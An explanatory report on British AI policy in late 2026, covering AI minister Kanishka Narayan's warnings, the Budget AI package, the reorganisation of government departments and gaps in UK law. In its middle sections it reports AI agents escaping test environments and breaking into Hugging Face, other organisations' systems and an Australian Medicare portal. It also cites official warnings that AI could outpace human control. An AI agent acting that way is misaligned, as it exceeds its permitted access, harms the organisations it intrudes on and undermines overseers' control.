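# The UK AI minister's warning that tech tycoons must not "let rip" with AI

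## What the minister said in October 2026, and who runs AI policy in Britain

On 24 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the United Kingdom's minister for artificial intelligence (AI), warned against allowing tech barons to "let rip" with the technology. The same morning the Treasury, the finance ministry, announced hundreds of millions of pounds of public spending on AI. The government wants more control over a few powerful companies and more AI, preferably British. The policy behind the warning covers the law, official testing of AI models, Budget funding, the country's dependence on foreign technology and state backing for British firms.

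Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, so a model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now. A model is a computer program whose abilities come from training on very large amounts of data, and a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software and summarising legal contracts. A handful of mostly American companies make frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but owned by the American company Alphabet.

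### The remark

The Press Association, the British news agency, reported the warning. In the opening line of *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, Hughes and Lloyd (2026) quoted only two of Narayan's words, "let rip", a British idiom for acting without restraint. "Tech barons" in that line and "tech tycoons" in the headline are outside the quotation marks and may be the journalists' paraphrase. The report's opening also said that Narayan saw a role for the UK in developing and harnessing AI, so he was not calling for the work to stop.

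It is unclear where he used the phrase. His written statement in the Treasury's announcement that morning does not contain it. He had spoken the day before on *Political Thinking*, a BBC podcast, and may have used it there or in a separate interview on the Saturday.

The podcast is the best guide to what Narayan meant. He said there that the British public and democracy had to "assert power rather than leave it to the tech bros and oligarchs", according to Koopman (2026), *AI minister hints at Budget measures as UK weighs tougher tech rules*, in the London business newspaper City AM. His complaint is that a few company owners are making choices that belong to voters, and "let rip" fits that complaint reasonably well.

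On the podcast, Narayan said he wanted the government to work on "building capability and capacity in the state" and not simply turn to regulation. He also said Britain needed its own technology to have any leverage abroad. According to Koopman, ministers were considering tougher rules at the time, but Narayan did not announce any.

On 1 October, Narayan called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Doomers expect AI to end in catastrophe, while boomers expect it to bring prosperity and want it soon. On 12 October, at Imperial College London, he explained more fully why he would not leave AI companies to police themselves (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

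By December, Narayan sounded closer to the doomers. On 2 December, Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction from the technology* that Narayan had suggested he was worried AI could cause human extinction. Earlier that week, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs he had been warned that AI could advance beyond human control.

The warning is probably a change of emphasis, though it looks like a change of mind. At a conference in late 2024, when he was a new backbench MP, Narayan had already argued for a "yes, and" approach that discussed catastrophic risks alongside nearer and smaller ones. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, a profile from his first ministerial appointment, reports the remark and describes him as certainly no doomer but familiar with the arguments.

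### The week of the Budget

The Budget is the government's main annual statement on tax and public spending. The chancellor of the exchequer, who runs the Treasury, delivers it as a speech to the House of Commons, and the official economic forecasts come out the same day. MPs then debate and vote on the tax changes. The chancellor in Burnham's government is John Healey, and his first autumn Budget fell on Wednesday 28 October 2026.

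Chancellors usually announce some of the Budget before Budget day. Taxes and forecasts dominate coverage on the day, so a modest spending package released the weekend before gets its own headlines and gives ministers something to discuss in interviews. Chancellors usually hold back tax changes that could move markets or that people could dodge with a few days' notice. The practice continues even though Speakers of the House of Commons have complained about it, because ministers are supposed to tell Parliament first. TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* described an AI announcement made shortly before the previous year's Budget, a £100 million scheme to buy chip technology from UK-based companies, as a normal "Budget teaser".

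The 2026 teaser began with a hint. On Friday 23 October Narayan suggested on the podcast that his discussions with Healey could lead to an AI announcement in the Budget, and gave no details. They came out that night. At one minute past midnight City AM published an account of a package worth more than £600 million, by Koopman (2026), in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*. The official text, 

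HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) followed at 6am, and a few hours later the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru carried the Press Association's report of the "let rip" warning. The timing suggests that the Treasury had already briefed journalists on the Friday, while Narayan was still only hinting.

Healey addressed his part of the message to people worried about their jobs, promising a "distinctively British approach to AI" that would not leave workers behind. Koopman noted that only days earlier Barclays had revealed plans to cut 5,000 jobs in an efficiency drive involving AI.

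Narayan's statement in the Treasury text was milder than his warning. It covered cyber attacks, biological threats and the danger of relying entirely on technology from overseas. He did not mention tech barons. On the same morning that the government warned against the power of big AI companies, it announced that two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, would give a new government laboratory free use of their models.

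On the Monday, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026), a report in the magazine Business Matters, went through the main items again. Healey delivered the Budget on the Wednesday, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the money for AI safety and British tech firms at more than £700 million.

### Who decides

Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026 and began rearranging the government the same day. Downing Street confirmed that Britain would no longer have a separate science department, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had been responsible for AI policy. Rishi Sunak's government had created it in 2023, according to Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business*.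 Most of DSIT went into an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, under Jonathan Reynolds. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary and Narayan's boss, lost her job.

The government justifies the change by arguing that technology runs through the whole economy and should not have its own department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) calls technology and innovation the foundation of all future industry, culture and public services, and says that DSIT's functions will do more good inside the departments that can use them. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work and supports the prime minister, took over the most important AI functions, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February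 2025.

Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’ on first day* and a longer analysis, Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, together show how responsibility for AI policy in Britain was divided.

| Part of government | What it handles since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute |
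| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science and innovation, including research and its commercial use |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Digital delivery, digital identity policy, online safety |
| Other departments | Use of AI in their own sectors |

Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the future home of the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's main website and online services, was still in question the day after the announcement.

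In the reshuffle, Burnham promoted Narayan to minister of state for AI, a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, and removed online safety from his brief. Narayan had been a junior minister for AI and online safety at DSIT since September 2025. He moved from Bihar in India to Cardiff at the age of 12, won a scholarship to Eton and studied at Oxford, then worked in the civil service, at the investment bank Lazard and in venture capital. He entered Parliament in 2024 as Labour MP for the Vale of Glamorgan in south Wales.

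He is also the first AI minister to attend cabinet, the weekly meeting of senior ministers at which the government takes or approves its main decisions. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him calling the invitation a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance". Reports at the time tended to describe him as simply being in the cabinet. *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty, 2026) said the role would "sit within cabinet", and Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* also described him as joining it.

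Dods Political Intelligence specifies more exactly that Narayan attends by invitation and is not a full member. He can argue his case at meetings, but unlike a secretary of state, he does not head a department or control its spending. Both of his departments have ministers senior to him.

### Doubts about the reorganisation

On the Saturday before Burnham took office, the trade body techUK and Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young companies, published an open letter to try to stop the abolition, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). Universities were unhappy too. Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, said that higher education did not want to be a small cog in a large business department.

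The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, made the most detailed objection. It argued that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and leave civil servants, businesses and research institutions unsure where they stand. The cost figure comes from the institute's 2019 study of earlier reorganisations and is not an estimate for this one. Most of DSIT's functions were returning to where they had been before 2023, an arrangement the institute thought DSIT had improved on. The argument about focus is harder to answer, because AI policy now sits apart from digital government and online safety, and officials who used to share a department have to coordinate across several.

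Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) granted that creating and scrapping a department in little more than three years wasted valuable time, but held that the clout and aptitude of ministers mattered more than how departments were organised. Narayan's appointment helped on that test. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, publicly welcomed it and praised his energy and clarity. Dods Political Intelligence reports that one industry figure credited the promotion with helping to avert a wider "revolt" over DSIT. It also cites Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, who feared that the AI minister would be less a "captain" than a "first mate" to a secretary of state.

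A new body, the Prime Ministerial AI Taskforce, complicates the chain of command further. Narayan leads it, but Lord Vallance, who had just stepped down as science minister, chairs it. The taskforce reports both to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. It is hard to tell who would have the final say in a dispute over money or staff, and Dods Political Intelligence warns that centres of influence could overlap unless the government spells this out.

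Parliament took up the reorganisation in September. The Science and Technology Committee received a letter from three senior ministers and then, on 15 September, heard from six witnesses, including the heads of the Institute for Government and Startup Coalition (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026).

Narayan cannot act on his "let rip" warning alone. New legal duties for AI companies would need the agreement of his cabinet colleagues and then a vote in Parliament, and new money has to come from Healey. An exchange of letters that autumn suggests that MPs were watching closely for a move. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later and confirmed that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject.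 He wrote that he had published an article in *The Times* and that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

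## Why the minister says AI companies cannot police themselves

Narayan gave his fullest reasons for not relying on the companies' own judgement at Base One, Imperial College London's centre for young science and technology firms, on 12 October 2026, twelve days before the "let rip" report. The phrase about policing comes from City AM's preview that morning, *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (Koopman, 2026), which did not put it in quotation marks. Narayan's own position was a little softer. He argued that neither technology companies nor the government could protect the country alone, according to *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026).

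### The argument of the speech

Narayan started with the Industrial Revolution. New machines made fortunes for some people, while children worked in the mills in horrifying conditions. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

He concluded from this that when technology changes the balance of power in a society, the government has to protect the people who are harmed. The state needs laws to do this, but also institutions with enough expertise to find out what is going on and act on it. He applied the same principle to jobs, promising that working people would not lose out because of AI.

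The speech left the link to self-policing largely unstated, but readers can infer it from the companies' incentives. A company that releases a powerful model collects the income from it, but if the model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than the public would, even if everyone who works there is honest. Competition adds to the pressure to take risks, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

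Narayan also cared about who makes the decisions. He called frontier AI a matter of national security but "also a question of democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). On that view, even a perfectly safe model could be a problem if a few owners decided how it changed everyone else's lives. His later complaint about tech barons is part of this argument.

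Narayan asked AI companies to listen when their own scientists warn of serious dangers, and to investigate when a model does something unexpected. He told any company that could not control the risks "do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is an appeal, and each company still decides for itself what counts as adequate control. However, he added that the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

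### The incidents behind it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Several went beyond the limits of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI published its own report on the episode in August. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by mid-October agents operated by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' systems. The July case fits Narayan's argument closely, because OpenAI was running the test and a different company suffered the break-in.

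Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, what rules required anyone to report such incidents, and how confident ministers were that developers tested their models properly before release. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

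On 12 October, the Cabinet Office partly addressed the question about reporting when it promised to look at ways of identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but happened not to. The promise suggests that ministers thought the existing arrangements were inadequate.

In the same letter, Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, the former government adviser who had welcomed Narayan's promotion. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how ministers had assessed it. A state needs people who understand AI to check on AI companies, but the companies want to hire the same people.

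In the speech, Narayan dwelt on an incident in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching health statistics got into a government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian authorities by email on 10 September, twelve weeks later. White describes it in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records. "But the incident should concern us. It concerns me," Narayan said, according to Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026). The delay is probably more worrying for a minister than the intrusion, because a government cannot respond to an incident it doesn't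 know about.

Warnings from inside the companies added to the pressure. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The post had 175 million views when *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) was published. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk at more than 10%. Nobody has a tested method for calculating this risk, so the figure is best read as a well-placed person's belief. Still, AI company employees see the models before outsiders do, which is a good reason to listen to them.

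In the week before the speech, three former OpenAI safety researchers accused the company of dismissing them for raising concerns. OpenAI denied this, saying that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety warnings, Koopman reported. OpenAI may well be right, but the case shows the difficulty with self-policing, because outsiders have only the company's own inquiry to go on.

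Some of the pressure came from more cautious figures, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. He called on governments to do more testing of frontier models before companies launch them, according to *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026). Bailey's job is to keep the financial system stable, and he has no AI product to sell.

### Factory inspectors and foreign companies

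The comparison with 1833 is a good one for enforcement. Earlier factory acts had relied largely on local magistrates, who rarely had the time or the will to check on mills. The four new inspectors had no other job, though Narayan admitted that four was "a modest beginning" and too few for the task. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, so it looks better placed, at least in numbers.

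Besides their expertise, the four inspectors had the power under the Factory Act of 1833 to enter mills, question the people inside and make rules that owners had to obey. Obstructing them was illegal. AISI, by contrast, mostly sees new models because the companies agree to show them. Narayan used the inspectors' story to argue that laws are not enough without institutions, but it equally shows that institutions need legal backing.

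A bigger problem is that most frontier companies do much of their training and testing in the United States, where British officials have no right to inspect them. Inspectors could visit the mills because they were in Lancashire, Yorkshire and other parts of the country. London-based Google DeepMind is the main exception among the AI companies. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download and run, after which there may be no company left to supervise. Narayan conceded that open distribution made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island", and he pointed to the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies as the opportunity to seek common rules.

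He also offered some evidence that Britain can make foreign companies comply. He said he had banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and had stood up to "the richest man in the world", apparently Elon Musk, and won. Those disputes were about services that people in Britain use, and a government can penalise or block a service within its own borders. An agent that escapes from a test in California is harder to regulate, because the failure happens before any product is on sale in Britain.

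Australia's experience suggests that a medium-sized country can get answers from an American AI company. An official inquiry there questioned OpenAI about its agents, and the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). However, the inquiry got its answers only after the event, once OpenAI had reported it.

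A mill was also much easier to inspect than an AI model, because an inspector could count the children and look at the clock. Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". If the maker of a model cannot be sure how it will behave, an inspector with less access will struggle too. The warning still supports Narayan's case, because it gives people less reason to trust a company's own assurances.

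### From "harden your defences" to human extinction

Narayan's public statements on risk became graver over the autumn. At the Labour Party's annual conference in Liverpool, he was asked about Coxon's post. In remarks that Ahmed reported on 28 September, he said that when people in the laboratories say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". He also said that countries had to "harden and build" their defences, and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient".

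He was much more doubtful about human extinction. His main concerns were cyber attacks, the spread of tools that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and models that go beyond what people have asked of them. He told Ahmed that turning these into a threat to human existence required "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe". Three days later, on 1 October, he complained to Politics Home that Westminster had too much "doomerism".

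The 12 October speech was gloomier about cyber security. Narayan said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that someone or something would breach Britain's defences. Ingham's headline left out the "likely". The warning on 24 October was about the power of company owners, and the part that the Press Association quoted did not mention extinction.

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister several times a year, and read from a letter by AISI. The institute believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence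 showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The institute was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people taking part. Companies already use AI to help build their next models. If people were no longer involved, new models could arrive faster than anyone could check the previous ones. AISI wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

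Burnham called it a dangerous tipping point, but said that the picture was not "all doom". He wanted the G20 to agree on four safeguards, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
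- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The point about independent experts is the Imperial College argument, now made as a proposal to other governments. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Narayan gave a round of radio interviews on 2 December. In *Ai Apocalypse*, Powell (2026) quotes him as telling Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried" about possible human extinction. The article largely retells a newspaper column, so it is weak evidence for his exact words, but it agrees with Lynch's Press Association report and with a Chinese-language account from Taiwan, 商傳媒's *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (2026), which describes him as "very worried".

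In the same interviews he suggested that people might open a second bank account in case a cyber attack cut them off from their money. He had two himself, "to add a bit of resilience", according to Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026). He called British banks some of the best protected institutions in the world, but said that each person had to take some responsibility. The advice is sensible, but slightly at odds with a speech about the state's duty to protect people harmed by AI.

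These statements are consistent about what to do. From September to December Narayan wanted stronger defences, good testing and international agreement, and he never called for a halt to AI development. Someone can also think that Westminster talks too much about doom and still worry about extinction, because a small chance of an enormous loss is worth worrying about.

Narayan's view of the extinction risk itself does seem to have changed. In September he saw "severe" logical obstacles, though he said he took the warnings seriously, and in December he was very worried. The AISI letter may explain part of the change, because it described one of the steps he had found hard to believe, a route from misbehaving software to a real loss of control. But in the passages Burnham used, the institute wrote of "potentially significant consequences for harm" and did not mention extinction, so Narayan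 went further than his own government's experts did in those passages.

### The case for leaving companies more room

AI companies do a good deal that British law does not require. At a summit Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish their methods for judging severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they would set themselves. These promises are very close to what Narayan asked of them at Imperial College.

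AI companies have also shown some restraint when it was expensive. OpenAI said in late September that its agents had again escaped from a closed test environment and that it was pausing training for a second time. That month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to "slow the pace" of capability gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded warmly, according to *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026). A company can stop a training run within hours, while a law takes months or years to pass. The company's engineers also know the model far better than any official does.

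When AI companies police themselves, nobody outside can hold them to their word. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Görgen criticises the deal as self-regulation turned into state policy. Competition is a related problem. Amodei addressed his appeal to the whole industry, presumably because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a lead.

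Altman has argued more directly for tolerating risk, saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. Caution can also hurt people, for example by delaying a useful medical tool. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Narayan would presumably agree, given what he said about democratic power.

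American polling gives Austin some support. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But the questions differed, and they were more about speed than trust in the companies. The polls are also a poor guide to opinion in Britain, where Narayan says the public expects the government to take the risks seriously.

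President Trump's objection is about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, and he has called talk of AI risks a hoax. He also said he had no concerns about extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Britain is not leading the AI race and has less to lose if it slows, but it still has to deal with Trump's position because the companies it most wants to influence are American. The White House has reportedly told G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules, which would make the agreement Burnham wants very difficult to reach.

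AI companies can choose where to put their laboratories and data centres, and a country may look like a risky place to build if it writes strict rules early or its ministers talk about extinction on the radio. The government plainly takes this concern seriously. Ingham reported that it wanted stronger safeguards while remaining a leading destination for AI investment. The size of the effect is hard to measure because companies that stay away seldom say why.

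Opponents of factory regulation once made a similar case. The economist Nassau Senior argued in 1837 that cotton mills earned their whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, so a shorter day would ruin them. Parliament limited the working day of women and young people to ten hours in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing. That counts against the more extreme forecasts, but mill owners had buildings and machinery in Britain that they could not easily move. OpenAI and Anthropic are already based abroad, and they could sell a new model in other countries before Britain.

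## What the law lets the government do, and what it is considering

Britain has no law written for frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report by MPs on Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, starts from that point. AI companies must still obey the laws that apply to everyone else, some of which carry large fines. A hypothetical American company can show how far those laws reach. It trains a new model in the United States, then offers it to the British public as a chatbot and to British businesses as a service they can build into their own products.

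### From training to an incident

| Stage | What British law requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the US | Data protection rules, if the company handles the personal data of people in Britain. Copyright law does not reach copying done abroad. | The data protection regulator |
| Testing | No duty to test the model or to show it to AISI | Nobody |
| Release | No approval needed. Online safety, consumer, equality and data protection law apply to the service. | Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and other regulators |
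| An incident | A report within 72 hours if a leak of personal data puts people at risk. No general duty to report an escaped AI agent. | The data protection regulator |

The company needs no permission to train its model and does not have to tell anyone in Britain about it. Narayan has suggested that copyright law is a serious obstacle to developing such models in Britain. At the Labour conference he said it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind there. He added that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), and so had in effect already banned it.

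Lawyers disagreed when Breese (2026) looked into the claim in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material without permission, the owners may sue, but it probably won't be prosecuted.

Copyright is even less of an obstacle to training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy, and Getty obtained permission to challenge that ruling. Under that ruling, our American company can train at home on material it could not lawfully copy in London, then sell the model in Britain.

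Testing is voluntary. In February 2026 Narayan told MPs and peers that he saw no reason to change AISI's legal position, because no other body had such good access to unreleased models (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that by September Anthropic had declined to give AISI early access to its latest model. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

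At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, pointed out that Britain approves medicines before anyone can sell them but has no such system for AI. Narayan did not dispute this, but he thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and said that regulators mostly check whether a product obeys the law after its release. She also asked which regulators could block a risky system before its release. The main example he could think of was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for leaving decisions about people to a machine. Those conditions mostly apply to the lender or employer that uses a model.

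Once a company releases a chatbot, the Online Safety Act applies if the chatbot searches the web live or lets users share content with one another. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can then fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing to deal with illegal content. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines on the same scale for misleading consumers.

The law is weakest on incidents caused by AI. Electricity companies and other operators of essential services must report serious disruption to their systems, but this duty does not extend to the developer of a model that causes the disruption. If an agent breaks into a company abroad, or tries to break into a British hospital and fails, its developer may not have to report it. The main hacking offence, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, applies only to a person who knows the access is unauthorised. That knowledge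 would be hard to prove against a developer whose agent did something nobody asked for. Victims could sue for negligence or breach of contract, at their own expense.

### Relying on existing regulators

Rishi Sunak's government chose this approach in 2023 and Labour has kept it. Each regulator applies its own laws to AI in its own field, so the financial regulator deals with AI in banks and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. The advantages include that the laws already exist, the regulators know their industries, and a bank must still meet its duties when it uses AI. Narayan told the human rights committee that AI was no different in this last respect from older statistical methods.

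The approach works less well for a general-purpose model. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model but answer to different regulators, none of which is responsible for the model itself. If the model has a dangerous flaw, each regulator may find only a symptom.

Ministers have not checked systematically for gaps in AI regulation. A Commons committee asked for a full analysis in 2023. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan in February whether anyone had completed it, he said he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He could answer questions about online safety, where his own department had found a gap, but not about regulators outside it.

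In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned him, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and objected that powerful developers could too easily pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. Those businesses are often smaller and less able to spot a fault. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole supply chain.

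### Where ministers have used or added powers

In his October speech, Narayan gave three examples of decisive action. They have different legal bases, and only one is a straightforward ban on a use of AI.

Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is a crime under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The offence took effect in February 2026; sharing such images was already illegal. Narayan can take credit for bringing the offence into force, but Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, three months before he became a minister. The offence applies to the person who creates the image. The government has gone further on child sexual abuse material, and Narayan told the human rights committee that model developers would also face criminal liability.

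The dispute with Elon Musk was about Grok, the chatbot built into his social network, X. In January 2026 people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and within days the company restricted the tool, before Ofcom had made any finding. Narayan later said that Britain's position had been "upheld in practice", which is a fair description. A public outcry in several countries and the threat of a large fine seem to have been enough to make the company act.

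Ofcom could act because X lets users share posts. The Act does not cover a standalone chatbot that does not search the web. Narayan acknowledged this gap in February and said that ministers were seeking a power to close it through the Crime and Policing Bill. The gap was still open almost ten months later, on 8 December, when the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to close it, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

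The ban on social media for under-16s is the least advanced of the three. Ministers sought the power in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to restrict children's access through regulations rather than a new Act. In October Narayan was proud of "announcing" the ban, but it will not bind any company until the regulations take effect. It is aimed at social networks, so it would impose no requirements on a frontier AI company that does not run one.

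### The AI bill

All three measures deal with what a service does to people in Britain, whereas the AI bill was supposed to cover the models themselves. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said later that year that the bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI an independent statutory body.

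Kyle then postponed the AI bill. Transformer reported that the official reason was to prepare a more comprehensive package, but that some suspected he did not want to anger the Trump administration, which opposes foreign regulation of American technology companies. Copyright was another deterrent, because musicians, writers and other creators had already delayed the government's data bill over the use of their work in AI training and could have tried to do the same to an AI bill. In September 2025 the industry expected a consultation within weeks, but no bill followed.

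Calls for an AI bill grew louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning and the reports of escaped agents. In his letter to Byrne of 23 September, Narayan ruled nothing out but emphasised how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond". He referred Byrne to his article in *The Times* for the government's approach. Days later, at the Labour conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

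These statements are compatible if "necessary" means adding to laws already on their way through Parliament, and that is what the government did next.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

This bill updates the 2018 rules that make operators of essential services protect their computer systems. It extends them to more businesses, including data centres, and lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service. On the day of his speech, Narayan told Parliament that he was considering how to strengthen the rules against AI cyber attacks and loss of control.

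The next day, Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their evidence, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials. The committee said it would judge the bill's new protections against what it had heard, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

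The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Its stated purpose was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again, with a consultation and detailed regulations to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. On her reading, if an energy company used an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and be covered by the law.

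Smith opposes the clause and gives it the broadest reading. Both accounts could still be accurate, because ministers often ask for a broad power and say they plan to use it narrowly. Her complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer. The government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day to debate it. The important details will come in regulations, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend.

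According to Townsend's *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (2026), other late amendments would let ministers restrict risky companies that supply technology to critical infrastructure. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

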